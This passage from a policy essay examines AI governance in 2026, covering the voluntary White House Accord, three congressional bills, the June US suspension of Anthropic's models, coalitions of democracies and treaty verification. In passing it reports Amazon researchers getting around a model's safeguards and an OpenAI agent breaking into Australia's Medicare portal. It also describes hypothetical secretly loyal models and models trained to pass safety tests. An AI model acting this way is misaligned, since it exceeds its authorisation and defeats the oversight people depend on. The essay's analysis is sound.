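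The companies that signed were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but did not sign. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly pitched the idea at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Nvidia signed even though its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had objected to pacing, which suggests that the accord was unlikely to slow any company down.

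The Accord's four commitments cover safety controls, internal monitoring, outside audits and oversight by company boards. They are not legally binding, as Kanchwala (2026) points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to *Newsweek Questions "Morally Binding" White House AI Accord* (2026).

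At first the commitments had no deadlines. The administration set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early December it agreed with the companies on the first deadlines. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company should have by then |
|---|---|
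| End of December 2026 | Its own staff team watching over model safety, an auditor from outside the company, and a public plan with dates for introducing technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Basic in-house standards for the controls and, as an aim only, a first compliance meeting of independent board members |

Dates are an improvement because anyone will soon be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor. But there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The minimum standards are internal, so the six companies could each adopt different ones. The last deadline is for a board meeting that companies only have to "aim" to hold, so a company can miss it without breaking its commitment.

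The Accord uses external auditors and board committees, as companies do for their accounts. Financial auditors also work for the companies they audit, but the system mostly functions because the law defines what they must check, who may do it and the penalties for lying. No such law covers the Accord's auditors. The Accord may still have some legal force, because American regulators can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception, but they would have to be willing to bring a case against companies that the White House had just praised.

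Two weeks before the signing, civil society organisations as different as Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and the Future of Life Institute had asked for something stronger. In a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), they wrote that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. They wanted the government to set the standards and require independent audits, while leaving states free to go further. Of these measures, the Accord offers only independent audits, which it does not make compulsory.

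### Three bills in Congress

By then, Congress had many AI proposals but had held no floor votes on them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In the Senate, John Kennedy was preparing a bill for an AI "kill switch", Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Senators said none of these was moving (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

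By December the proposals had become much more detailed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
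| Control over release | Government can block dangerous models | Every advanced model needs approval | Government can block dangerous models |
| Limits on the pace of progress | None directly | None directly | CAISI could require them |
| Republican sponsor | No | No | Yes, Maloy |

The SAFE AI Act would meet all three of the civil society groups' demands, and it is the only one of the three bills to deal directly with recursive self-improvement. Under it, CAISI, which now mainly tests models, could make a company limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and keep people meaningfully involved in its research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The FRONTIER Act would not meet the first demand because it contains no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would turn the administration's current case-by-case control over releases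 into a formal licensing system.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift. A year earlier, Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

A weak federal law could be worse than none if it ended the debate. In October Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's leaked draft was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and could shut a policy window that had seemed wide open. This is an unusual form of the attention version of the argument, because passing a first law is what closes the window. The fear is reasonable if the law blocks states from acting, but less so if it leaves them free to act, because the states could keep pressing Congress to do more.

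The three bills have very little time left in this Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the next Congress, and nearly all the sponsors are Democrats, so the bills should have a better chance of getting a vote. To become law, they would still need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

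### How far rules lag behind AI

METR's measure of AI progress gives a rough way to compare the pace of rulemaking with the pace of AI. It estimates the length of software tasks that the best model can complete about half the time, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled person.

| Measure | Proposed | Applied | Months | Task length when proposed | Task length when applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
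| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 | About 10 seconds | About 2 hours |
| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | About 40 minutes | About 5 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | About 1 hour | More than 12 hours |
| White House Accord, first deadlines | September 2026 | December 2026 | 3 | More than 12 hours | More than 12 hours |

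The starting dates for Europe and California are misleading. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and the European Parliament adopted its version of such rules only in June 2023, 26 months before the rules applied. California's 12 months leave out SB 1047, the failed bill that led to SB 53. California took 23 months when counted from that bill's introduction in February 2024. Binding rules on frontier models have therefore taken about two years in all three places. During California's 23 months, the task length grew from about five minutes to about five hours.

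The SAFE AI Act would probably take at least as long. The government could order an emergency halt to a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed the Act in January 2027. METR thinks Anthropic has probably reached twice the old pace of progress. At that pace, 18 months would bring three years' worth of change.

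How much a delay matters depends on the kind of rule. A duty to report serious incidents can cover kinds of incident that nobody foresaw when the law passed, but a threshold based on computing power becomes outdated as algorithms improve. California's law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer could match such a model two years later with about a ninth of the computing power and stay well below the threshold. To address this problem, the law requires officials to review the definitions every year.

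The White House measure is the fastest in the table and also the weakest. The White House could set deadlines within three months because the companies had agreed to them and could ignore them without penalty.

### What 24 countries are ready to do

Qiao and colleagues assessed how well 24 countries are prepared for the risks of frontier AI. The assessment covers 22 capabilities in six areas, ranging from laws to cross-border cooperation. Researchers used public evidence up to 31 August 2026 to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They then placed each country in one of five tiers for each capability, from S at the top to D at the bottom. They count S and A as "relatively stable arrangements".

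| Capability | Countries in the top two tiers |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Monitoring signs of risk | About two-thirds |
| Taking part in international bodies | More than half |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | About 40 percent |
| Attacking models to find weaknesses, and auditing their safety | Fewer than 40 percent |
| Sharing warnings and holding exercises across borders | Fewer than 30 percent |
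| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Controlling how AI is deployed | About a fifth |

Countries are much better at joining international bodies than at doing difficult work through them. The questions on participation cover whether a country has signed joint statements or hosted a conference, among other things. The questions on cross-border cooperation cover whether it shares information about AI risks, issues joint safety notices or takes part in multinational exercises. An AI agent that escapes in one country would test cross-border cooperation, which most of these governments have barely practised.

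The lowest figure partly reflects how the researchers defined the tiers. To reach tier A for deployment control, a country must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. A country with excellent rules that has had no reason to use them would get B at best. This is reasonable, since an untested power may not work, but it means the other four-fifths of countries are not necessarily defenceless.

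The assessment is also a poor measure of democracies. Its sample includes China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Viet Nam, and it publishes no overall scores or rankings, so readers can't work out how the democracies did on their own. Countries that publish little look worse than they are, and the researchers count EU rules separately for France, Germany and Italy. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, published the assessment, and two of the three project leaders work at Chinese institutions. But nothing in the results obviously favours China, and the weakness in incident reporting fits what happened in the summer of 2026, when the public learned of Anthropic's test failures from the company itself.

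### Too slow, or not seriously tried?

Democracies can coordinate quickly. The G7 agreed on its code of conduct in five months. In Seoul in May 2024, countries committed to a network of safety institutes, which held its first meeting that November. These agreements required governments to give up very little, so they are better evidence of how fast diplomats can work than of how governments would behave if cooperation required sacrifices.

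The controls on chipmaking machines are a better test, because they cost ASML and Japanese companies sales in China. The United States announced its controls in October 2022. Japan's took effect nine months later and the Dutch ones 11 months later, about half the time that Europe and California needed to regulate frontier models. Few governments had to agree, each could use its existing export laws, and the United States pressed the others hard. None of these conditions has applied to rules for frontier models.

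The Council of Europe's treaty is the best evidence that coordination itself is the obstacle. Governments negotiated for about two years and produced a text that largely lets each state decide how to handle private companies. A coalition that tried to regulate frontier developers by treaty could easily end up with a similarly weak compromise after a long negotiation. The EU avoided that outcome because a majority of its members can outvote the rest, a power that no wider group of democracies has.

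Otherwise, the long delays have mostly been domestic. California needed two attempts to pass a frontier safety law, and Congress has not passed one. No group of democratic governments has formally proposed common, binding limits on how companies develop frontier models, so on that central question the record is mainly evidence that they have not seriously tried.

This is only partly encouraging for supporters of a coalition. Perhaps governments did not try because the United States would not have agreed, and its reluctance would hinder a new attempt just as much. The allies could prepare in case the United States changes its mind by agreeing now on common tests and an incident-reporting system, neither of which requires a treaty or an act of Congress. Congress could then write a new law using methods already in use in several countries, which might shorten the 18-month wait.

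## Can allies and citizens trust those who would lead?

In June 2026, the US government abruptly cut off foreign access to two of the most capable American AI models. Access returned within three weeks, but allies still have no guarantee that Washington won't cut them off again. American citizens have little control over these decisions either, because officials have kept the rules for reviewing new models secret. A coalition led by the United States would inherit both problems.

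### The summer of 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. A developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order expressly did not authorise compulsory licences. Heath (2026) objected in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order relied on broad executive discretion and tried to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

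A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations could use it to defend against cyberattacks. Amazon researchers then got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary about this. About a day later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

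In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including competitors', could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but in July, Rasser wrote that it was still unclear whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims.

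The legal basis was also doubtful. Export law covers sending technology abroad or releasing it to a foreigner, but a foreigner who uses a model on American servers never receives the software. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June. The government and Anthropic were already feuding because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how its models would be used. Some people would call the June order retaliation. Rasser's criticism applies whether or not it was, since he thinks even sound evidence of danger should go through a proper process.

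The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 had returned a few days earlier, but at first only for a group of American organisations. Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company promised the government expanded early access to future models, along with staff and computing power for testing. These promises were voluntary, but Anthropic was in a poor position to refuse after having two products shut down. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

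Officials finished the framework around the end of July but did not publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that large companies had read it while open-source developers were mostly left out. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for its release (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, including the seven-page framework (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*).

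A government may have good reason to hide how it tests models for hacking ability, because attackers could learn from the tests. But Protect Democracy had also asked which organisations counted as trusted partners and what legal authority the government was relying on. Disclosing that legal authority seems unlikely to help an attacker.

### What allies lost and what they were promised

The cutoff did little economic damage. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. But AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable and still available, and that most European businesses didn't need the best model.

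Unequal access was a more serious problem in cyberdefence. The EU got access to Anthropic's earlier Mythos model about two months after the first American organisations did, and no European bank had it in mid-June, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). During such a delay, an American company can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in its software, while a European company running the same kind of software cannot.

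The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the order. President Macron called the order "strictly nationalist", pleaded with Washington to share its best models and promised more money for French AI (Newsday, 2026). Leaders discussed exempting "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. They also promised to coordinate more closely on the risks of advanced AI (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026).

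Four months later the allies had gained very little. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that the EU joined Pax Silica, the American-led chip supply alliance, in late June and received an informal assurance that it would not have to copy American chip controls. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, had mainly wanted a guarantee of future access to American chips and models, but he did not get even an informal one.

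In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). By 11 October the administration had reportedly dropped the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Joint testing is one of the few things democracies have done well together on frontier AI, and for a few weeks it depended on permission from the White House.

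Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argues that Europeans are wrong to see the June order as a deliberate "kill switch" against allies. Reiners agrees, calling the order a hasty response with the only tool officials had. He adds that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies could do so without shutting down its own most profitable companies. Their account of the motive is convincing, especially since Americans lost access too. But a hospital that relies on an American model needs to know whether the model will work tomorrow, and an accidental shutdown interrupts its work as much as a hostile one.

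Europe's main response is to build more of its own technology. Shortly before the cutoff, the European Commission announced a package that aims to triple data centre capacity in five to seven years. It targets €422 billion of investment over a decade, although the Commission has not confirmed how to finance it (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). If transformative AI arrives by 2030, much of this capacity will come too late.

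AI Frontiers suggests a faster way to gain bargaining power. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control parts of the chip supply chain that American companies can't replace, so together they could hurt the United States if Washington cut them off. That would make a coalition more equal but harder to run, because its members would be preparing to use their shared supply chain against each other. A guarantee of access would put less strain on everyone. Because a president could withdraw an informal promise as quickly as Lutnick sent his letter, the guarantee would need to be in a statute or treaty.

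### Which members count as democracies?

A coalition of democracies also needs to decide who qualifies, and several likely members have become less democratic. Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries' political rights and civil liberties out of 100, lowered the US score from 94 for 2010 to 84 for 2024. Neither score covers President Trump's second term. V-Dem, a research project in Gothenburg that relies on expert ratings, has classed India as an electoral autocracy since its 2021 report. India nevertheless joined Pax Silica in February 2026.

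South Korea, which makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, shows how quickly a democracy can come under threat. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Within hours, lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law. The court that later removed Yoon from office partly credited citizens who resisted and soldiers and police who carried out orders half-heartedly.

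South Korean democracy survived partly because people hesitated, and AI systems trained to obey might not. This is Amodei's worry about automated armies, and a 2025 Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson and two colleagues, develops it further. They describe three routes to a coup:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that answer only to him.
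- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside a developer trains a model to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. If that model helps to build later ones, it could pass the loyalty on.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people control much better AI than anyone else has, and use it to plan and carry out a seizure of power.

Nobody has attempted any of these, so the report analyzes what could happen. Exclusive access is the most awkward route for supporters of a coalition, because export controls, secrecy and a small number of approved developers help keep AI from rivals but also reduce the number of people inside democracies who could notice or resist its misuse. Davidson and his colleagues recommend sharing advanced capabilities among several institutions that can check each other.

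Amodei proposes legal safeguards. Courts or a review panel might control an "off switch" for autonomous weapons, and governments would not be allowed to use fully autonomous weapons against their own citizens. The US government could no longer get around privacy law by buying bulk data from companies. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action would have a right to AI at least as capable as the AI the government was using against them. That last rule would limit how officials could use their early access under the June order, because for up to 30 days they might have a model that no defence lawyer could use.

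He also worries about companies, citing the East India Company, which took on some of the powers of a state. He wants AI companies to divide power internally and mentions Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. The trust may help, but Anthropic designed it and citizens have no vote in it.

### Who sets the pace?

Karpf thinks Amodei is probably sincere but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his worries, since he was not worried enough to delay selling shares in Anthropic. Karpf's most specific criticism concerns embedded evaluators, the outside experts who would work inside AI companies. Supervisors in banks have influence because the law requires them to be there and the government can impose heavy fines. An evaluator at Anthropic would sit beside staff who earn far more, with entry-level salaries around $400,000. Karpf expects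 evaluators to apply for jobs at the company or be outmatched by it. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

Amodei's November proposals partly address this by making embedded evaluators compulsory, but they don't solve the problem of pay. The heavy redactions during METR's work at Anthropic support Karpf, but METR also publicly criticised the company's August risk report, which a captured evaluator would have been unlikely to do.

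In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) criticises the government as much as the companies. She quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman saying the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, and objects that nobody elected him to make that choice. President Trump threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission attended the signing of the voluntary White House Accord while his agency was already investigating the industry. He announced the investigation the next morning, and days later Trump appointed him to the task force that manages relations with the same companies. Austin argues that this lets the administration approve the cooperation it likes and threaten to prosecute the rest.

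OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up their own safety body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin points out that a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees the stockbrokers' organisation, but no agency would oversee the AI companies' version.

She cites polls to show that the public wants something different. In a *Wall Street Journal* poll, 57 percent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI, and 63 percent favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

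The 63 percent figure combines AI development with data centres, so it may include people who mainly object to higher electricity bills or a large building nearby. It also doesn't show how many would still want a pause if China continued. The 86 percent figure is better evidence on safety rules because the question included a trade-off. Even with these doubts, the polls are a problem for the lead version of the critical window argument. If most Americans would accept slower progress, a coalition meant to keep democracies ahead may be pursuing a goal that matters less to the citizens of its largest member than to their leaders.

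### Could a global citizens' assembly decide?

Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang would let ordinary people decide how fast to develop AI. They see the AI race as a "stag hunt", after a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if none leaves to chase a hare. In their view, a disaster would hurt the winner of the race too, so each player will hold back if it trusts the others to do the same.

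Trust has to be very high when a slowdown depends on several companies. If six companies were each 90 percent likely, independently, to keep to one, the chance that all six would do so would be only 53 percent. At 98 percent each, it would be 89 percent. Landemore and Tang conclude that companies and governments need reliable verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators who are hired by the companies and apply the companies' own risk limits could not reassure a competitor, let alone a rival government. An assembly independent of both companies and governments might reassure them.

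Organizers of citizens' assemblies normally choose members by lottery, often adjusting the selection so that the group matches the population in age, sex and education. Experts brief the members, who discuss the question in small groups and then vote on recommendations. Four earlier assemblies give some idea of how this might work for AI.

| Assembly | Members | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
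| Ireland, on abortion, 2016–17 | 99 and a chair | About five months | A referendum legalised abortion in 2018 |
| France, on climate, 2019–20 | 150 | About nine months | The government weakened or dropped many proposals |
| Global Assembly on climate, 2021 | 100 | About three months | Presented at a UN summit, with no duty on governments to act |
| Taiwan, on fraudulent online adverts, 2024 | About 450 | One day online | Parliament passed a law within about four months |

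Members could be selected fairly, but the results would be uncomfortable. In a global assembly of 100 people chosen in proportion to population, about 17 would come from China, 18 from India and four from the United States. According to V-Dem in 2025, almost three-quarters of the world's people live under autocracies, so many members would go home to governments that could punish them for their votes. Secret ballots and anonymity would help, but independence from national governments would be much harder to achieve than independence from AI companies.

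A bigger difficulty is that no existing law would make a company or state obey a global assembly. In France, Macron promised to pass on the climate convention's proposals "without filter" but rejected some of them. Companies and governments would need to make commitments to an AI assembly before it met, without knowing what it would decide. Citizens could decide how much risk was acceptable, but they could not inspect AI models themselves, so they would need evaluators to find out whether a model exceeded that level.

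An assembly could not review each new model, since the waiting period in Amodei's proposed speed limit is only 60 to 90 days. It could instead meet once or twice a year to set the limits, which evaluators would then apply. The Taiwanese example suggests that a narrow question can take very little time, but organisers of a global assembly would have to translate everything and find members who had never used AI, so the first one would probably take most of a year to arrange. A single country could start sooner, and its parliament could turn the assembly's recommendations into law.

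### Does urgency weaken democracy?

Governments that believe they have only a few years to act may feel justified in skipping the procedures that make them democratic, and the argument that time is short makes doing so easier to defend. The events of June fit this worry. Officials shut down a commercial product with a letter sent late on a Friday afternoon, offered no written evidence and relied on a law that may not apply. They then wrote the permanent rules in secret.

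Emergency powers also tend to last. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The US government later used one section of the act to secretly collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Congress had given that section an expiry date but kept renewing it, and most citizens learned of the programme only from a leak in 2013. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. Expiry dates are a good way to keep early rules open to correction, but they work badly when the public can't see how officials use the rules.

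But the June episode can also support the case for early action. Officials used export controls because Congress had given them nothing better. Rasser argues that without a proper institution, the government can end up basing its decisions on one company's unverified claims about another. He wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with purpose-built emergency powers and protection against industry capture. Anthropic itself supports letting the government block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set by statute.

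Such a law could let officials suspend a model immediately, then require them to give written reasons and persuade a judge within, say, 14 days. Under that rule, the June suspension, which lasted 18 days, would have needed a judge's approval for its last four. The law could keep the details of hacking tests classified but require officials to disclose who chooses the trusted partners and on what grounds.

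Slower government gives citizens more control over AI only if their representatives use the time to make rules. According to Šucha's figures, private companies already control most of AI's computing power and talent. While legislatures wait, the heads of these companies decide how much risk to take and write the voluntary standards for judging it. The public has no vote on those decisions, and the standards may be hard to replace.

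The objection from emergency politics is strong against executive orders and secret frameworks, but much weaker against legislation passed quickly but in public. California's legislature passed SB 53 about eight months after its introduction, with open debate and recorded votes. That is slower than issuing a Commerce Department letter, but fast enough to act before the window closes under all but the shortest forecasts.

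## Can a coalition of democracies succeed without China and the rest of the world?

Without China's cooperation, a coalition of democracies could still control most of the supply of advanced chips. But it could not stop an accident or attack that began with a Chinese model, and its pursuit of a decisive lead might give Beijing a reason to act against it. Washington and Beijing have started to talk about AI incidents, but neither has agreed to limit what its companies build.

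### Who has no seat

Jordan Ryan, a former UN assistant secretary-general, welcomes Amodei's call for compulsory testing but objects to his proposed coalition. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, written for the Toda Peace Institute in June 2026, he argues that governing a global risk takes both verification and legitimacy. Inspectors need to see the places where the danger arises, including those in countries the coalition distrusts. Governments are also more likely to obey rules they helped to write.

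Ryan complains that developing countries appear only once in Amodei's June essay, as recipients of benefits the coalition might hand out. Yet many of them are especially exposed to AI-assisted attacks, because their hospitals have little spare capacity, their cyberdefences are weak and their economies depend on a few digital platforms. He thinks leaving them out would harm democracies more than it would harm other states, because democracies base their authority as rule-makers on letting others take part.

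His point about visibility will probably matter more in a few years. A coalition that included the United States could inspect most of the places that produce frontier models. But anyone can run an open-weight model anywhere, and these models are only months behind the best closed ones. The coalition would see where a dangerous capability first appeared but not where people later used it.

Even a close US ally may be told late about an incident involving American AI. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) recounts how an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Görgen describes governments of the Global South as bystanders while American companies and the White House decide who has authority over AI. Those governments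 can also turn to China for models and data centres, so the coalition could lose influence by excluding them.

Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification "before the next major leap in capability", and to give the most exposed countries a central role in setting standards. Arms-control experts would help design inspections that work between rivals. A body with wider membership than any one coalition would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This last step is the hardest, because such a body could restrict an American model only if American law made its decisions binding. His deadline was also very tight, and developers have released stronger models since June.

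### Do small groups grow?

Defenders of a coalition usually argue that a few like-minded governments can agree quickly and admit others later. An article in UN Today, a magazine for UN staff, calls a comprehensive treaty unrealistic and verification "close to impossible", because AI is hard to define, measure and monitor. It proposes that major powers begin with common risk thresholds, testing standards and incident reports. This supports starting with a small group, but not necessarily one of democracies, since China is a major power.

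A small group can spread its rules widely without the legitimacy Ryan asks for, as the Financial Action Task Force did with its standards against money laundering. The G7 countries founded the task force in 1989, and it began with 16 members. China joined in 2007, and more than 200 countries and territories have now committed to its standards. Many had little say in writing those standards but feared losing access to banks if they ignored them.

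By contrast, CoCom, the Western group that restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc, never admitted the Soviet Union. Its members dissolved it in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. China could join the group on money laundering because that group was not set up to hold China back. China might eventually adopt the safety standards of Amodei's coalition too, if they were separate from the coalition's chip embargo.

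### What inspectors would have to check

Amodei's third step towards pacing AI, an agreement with authoritarian governments, relies on verification. How hard the agreement would be to verify depends on what the governments promise.

| Promise | What inspectors would need | How a government or company could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Keep training runs below a set size | A register of chips, visits to data centres and records of what the chips did | Hide chips, or split a run between sites |
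| Test models before release | Agreed tests and outside evaluators | Submit a weaker version, or train the model to pass |
| Wait before using a new model to improve the next one | Evaluators inside the company with access to its systems | Use the model secretly at another site |
| Report serious incidents | Independent researchers who can find unreported ones | Stay silent |

A limit on training is probably the easiest of these to inspect from outside, because it involves physical equipment. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips uses roughly as much electricity as a small city, so satellites and power records can help locate it. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors could then compare a sample of these records with what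 the developer declared.

Inspectors could check a small sample of chips. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden training run. Inspectors who checked 300 registered chips at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one from that run. But if the country had kept those 10,000 chips off the register, checking registered chips would not reveal them.

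A deal would first need an accurate count of chips, and nobody outside China has one for China's. Export controls make counting harder, because a company with smuggled chips will not want to register them. The deal might need an amnesty for smuggled chips, which the US government would find hard to accept while prosecuting the smugglers.

Inspectors must also be able to catch cheating without learning how to copy the model. A similar problem helped to defeat efforts to verify compliance with the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The convention banned biological weapons but set up no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after joining. Governments negotiated an inspection system from 1995 until July 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the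 secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories.

AI has the same dual-use problem. A factory can grow microbes for a vaccine or for a weapon, and a data centre can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. The country that ended the talks also led in the technology and had a great deal to hide, as the United States does in AI. But a weapons laboratory can fit inside an ordinary building, while training a frontier model takes a huge data centre. So the lesson is less discouraging for limits on training than for rules about what a company does with a finished model.

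Ryan concludes from the failure in 2001 that governments should start designing AI verification early. That is sensible, but the talks could still take years. If they began in 2027 and took as long as the formal negotiations on biological weapons, they would end in 2033. Engineers could start building and testing the verification tools before diplomats agreed on how to use them.

### How a closing window can cause conflict

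Stephen Van Evera's *Causes of War* (1999) argues that war becomes more likely when states expect the balance of power to shift sharply. A state that expects to be weaker later has reason to attack before its window closes, and this expectation can be dangerous even if it is mistaken.

Japan was in this position in 1941. The United States was building a much larger navy, and Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 percent of the size of the American fleet in 1941 to about 30 percent in 1944. That summer, the United States cut off Japan's oil. The embargo was meant to restrain Japan, but it also gave Japan a reason to act soon. Japan attacked in December, although several of its leaders doubted that it could win a long war.

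The two sides could usually avoid a destructive war by making a deal. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains why they may fail to. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100. Each now has an even chance of winning a war and would lose 10 by fighting, win or lose, so fighting is worth 40 to each. The state gaining power could offer the other 40 and keep 60, and neither would be worse off than if they fought.

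The offer fails if power is about to shift too far. If the stronger state will later have a 90 percent chance of winning, it could then get 80 by fighting and would no longer accept 60. The weaker state foresees this, so it fights now. If the stronger state's chance will rise only to 65 percent, fighting later will be worth 55 to it, so it will keep its promise. In this example, the stronger state will break its promise if the shift is greater than 20 percentage points, which matches the combined cost of the war.

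A war between nuclear powers would do far more damage. If the damage to each side were 60, fighting now would be worth less than nothing, and even a very large shift would not justify it. The theory therefore does not predict that China would start a major war over AI. It gives more reason to worry about less destructive measures, such as sabotaging data centres, stealing model weights or putting pressure on Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced processors. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that states will sabotage a rival that comes close to dominating AI.

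In this model, the danger comes from the gap growing, not from its size. Chinese models have stayed within a few months of American ones for most of the period since 2023, so Beijing has little reason to think it must act before it falls too far behind. Achieving Anthropic's goal of a 12-to-24-month lead that keeps growing would change that. Chinese leaders would also have reason to act if they believed Amodei's warning that a country three years behind could be hopelessly outmatched.

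The United States would also have a reason to act early against China if it expected China to pull ahead, as some Americans proposed doing against the Soviet Union in the 1940s. Giving up the lead would therefore not remove the danger. A coalition could reduce the danger by agreeing to limits that inspectors can check, or by offering China a realistic way to share in the benefits.

### How China has responded

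For years, Chinese officials have objected to the idea of a closed coalition. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi announced in October 2023, opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against reckless competition between countries and compared AI safety to the brakes that let a driver accelerate with confidence.

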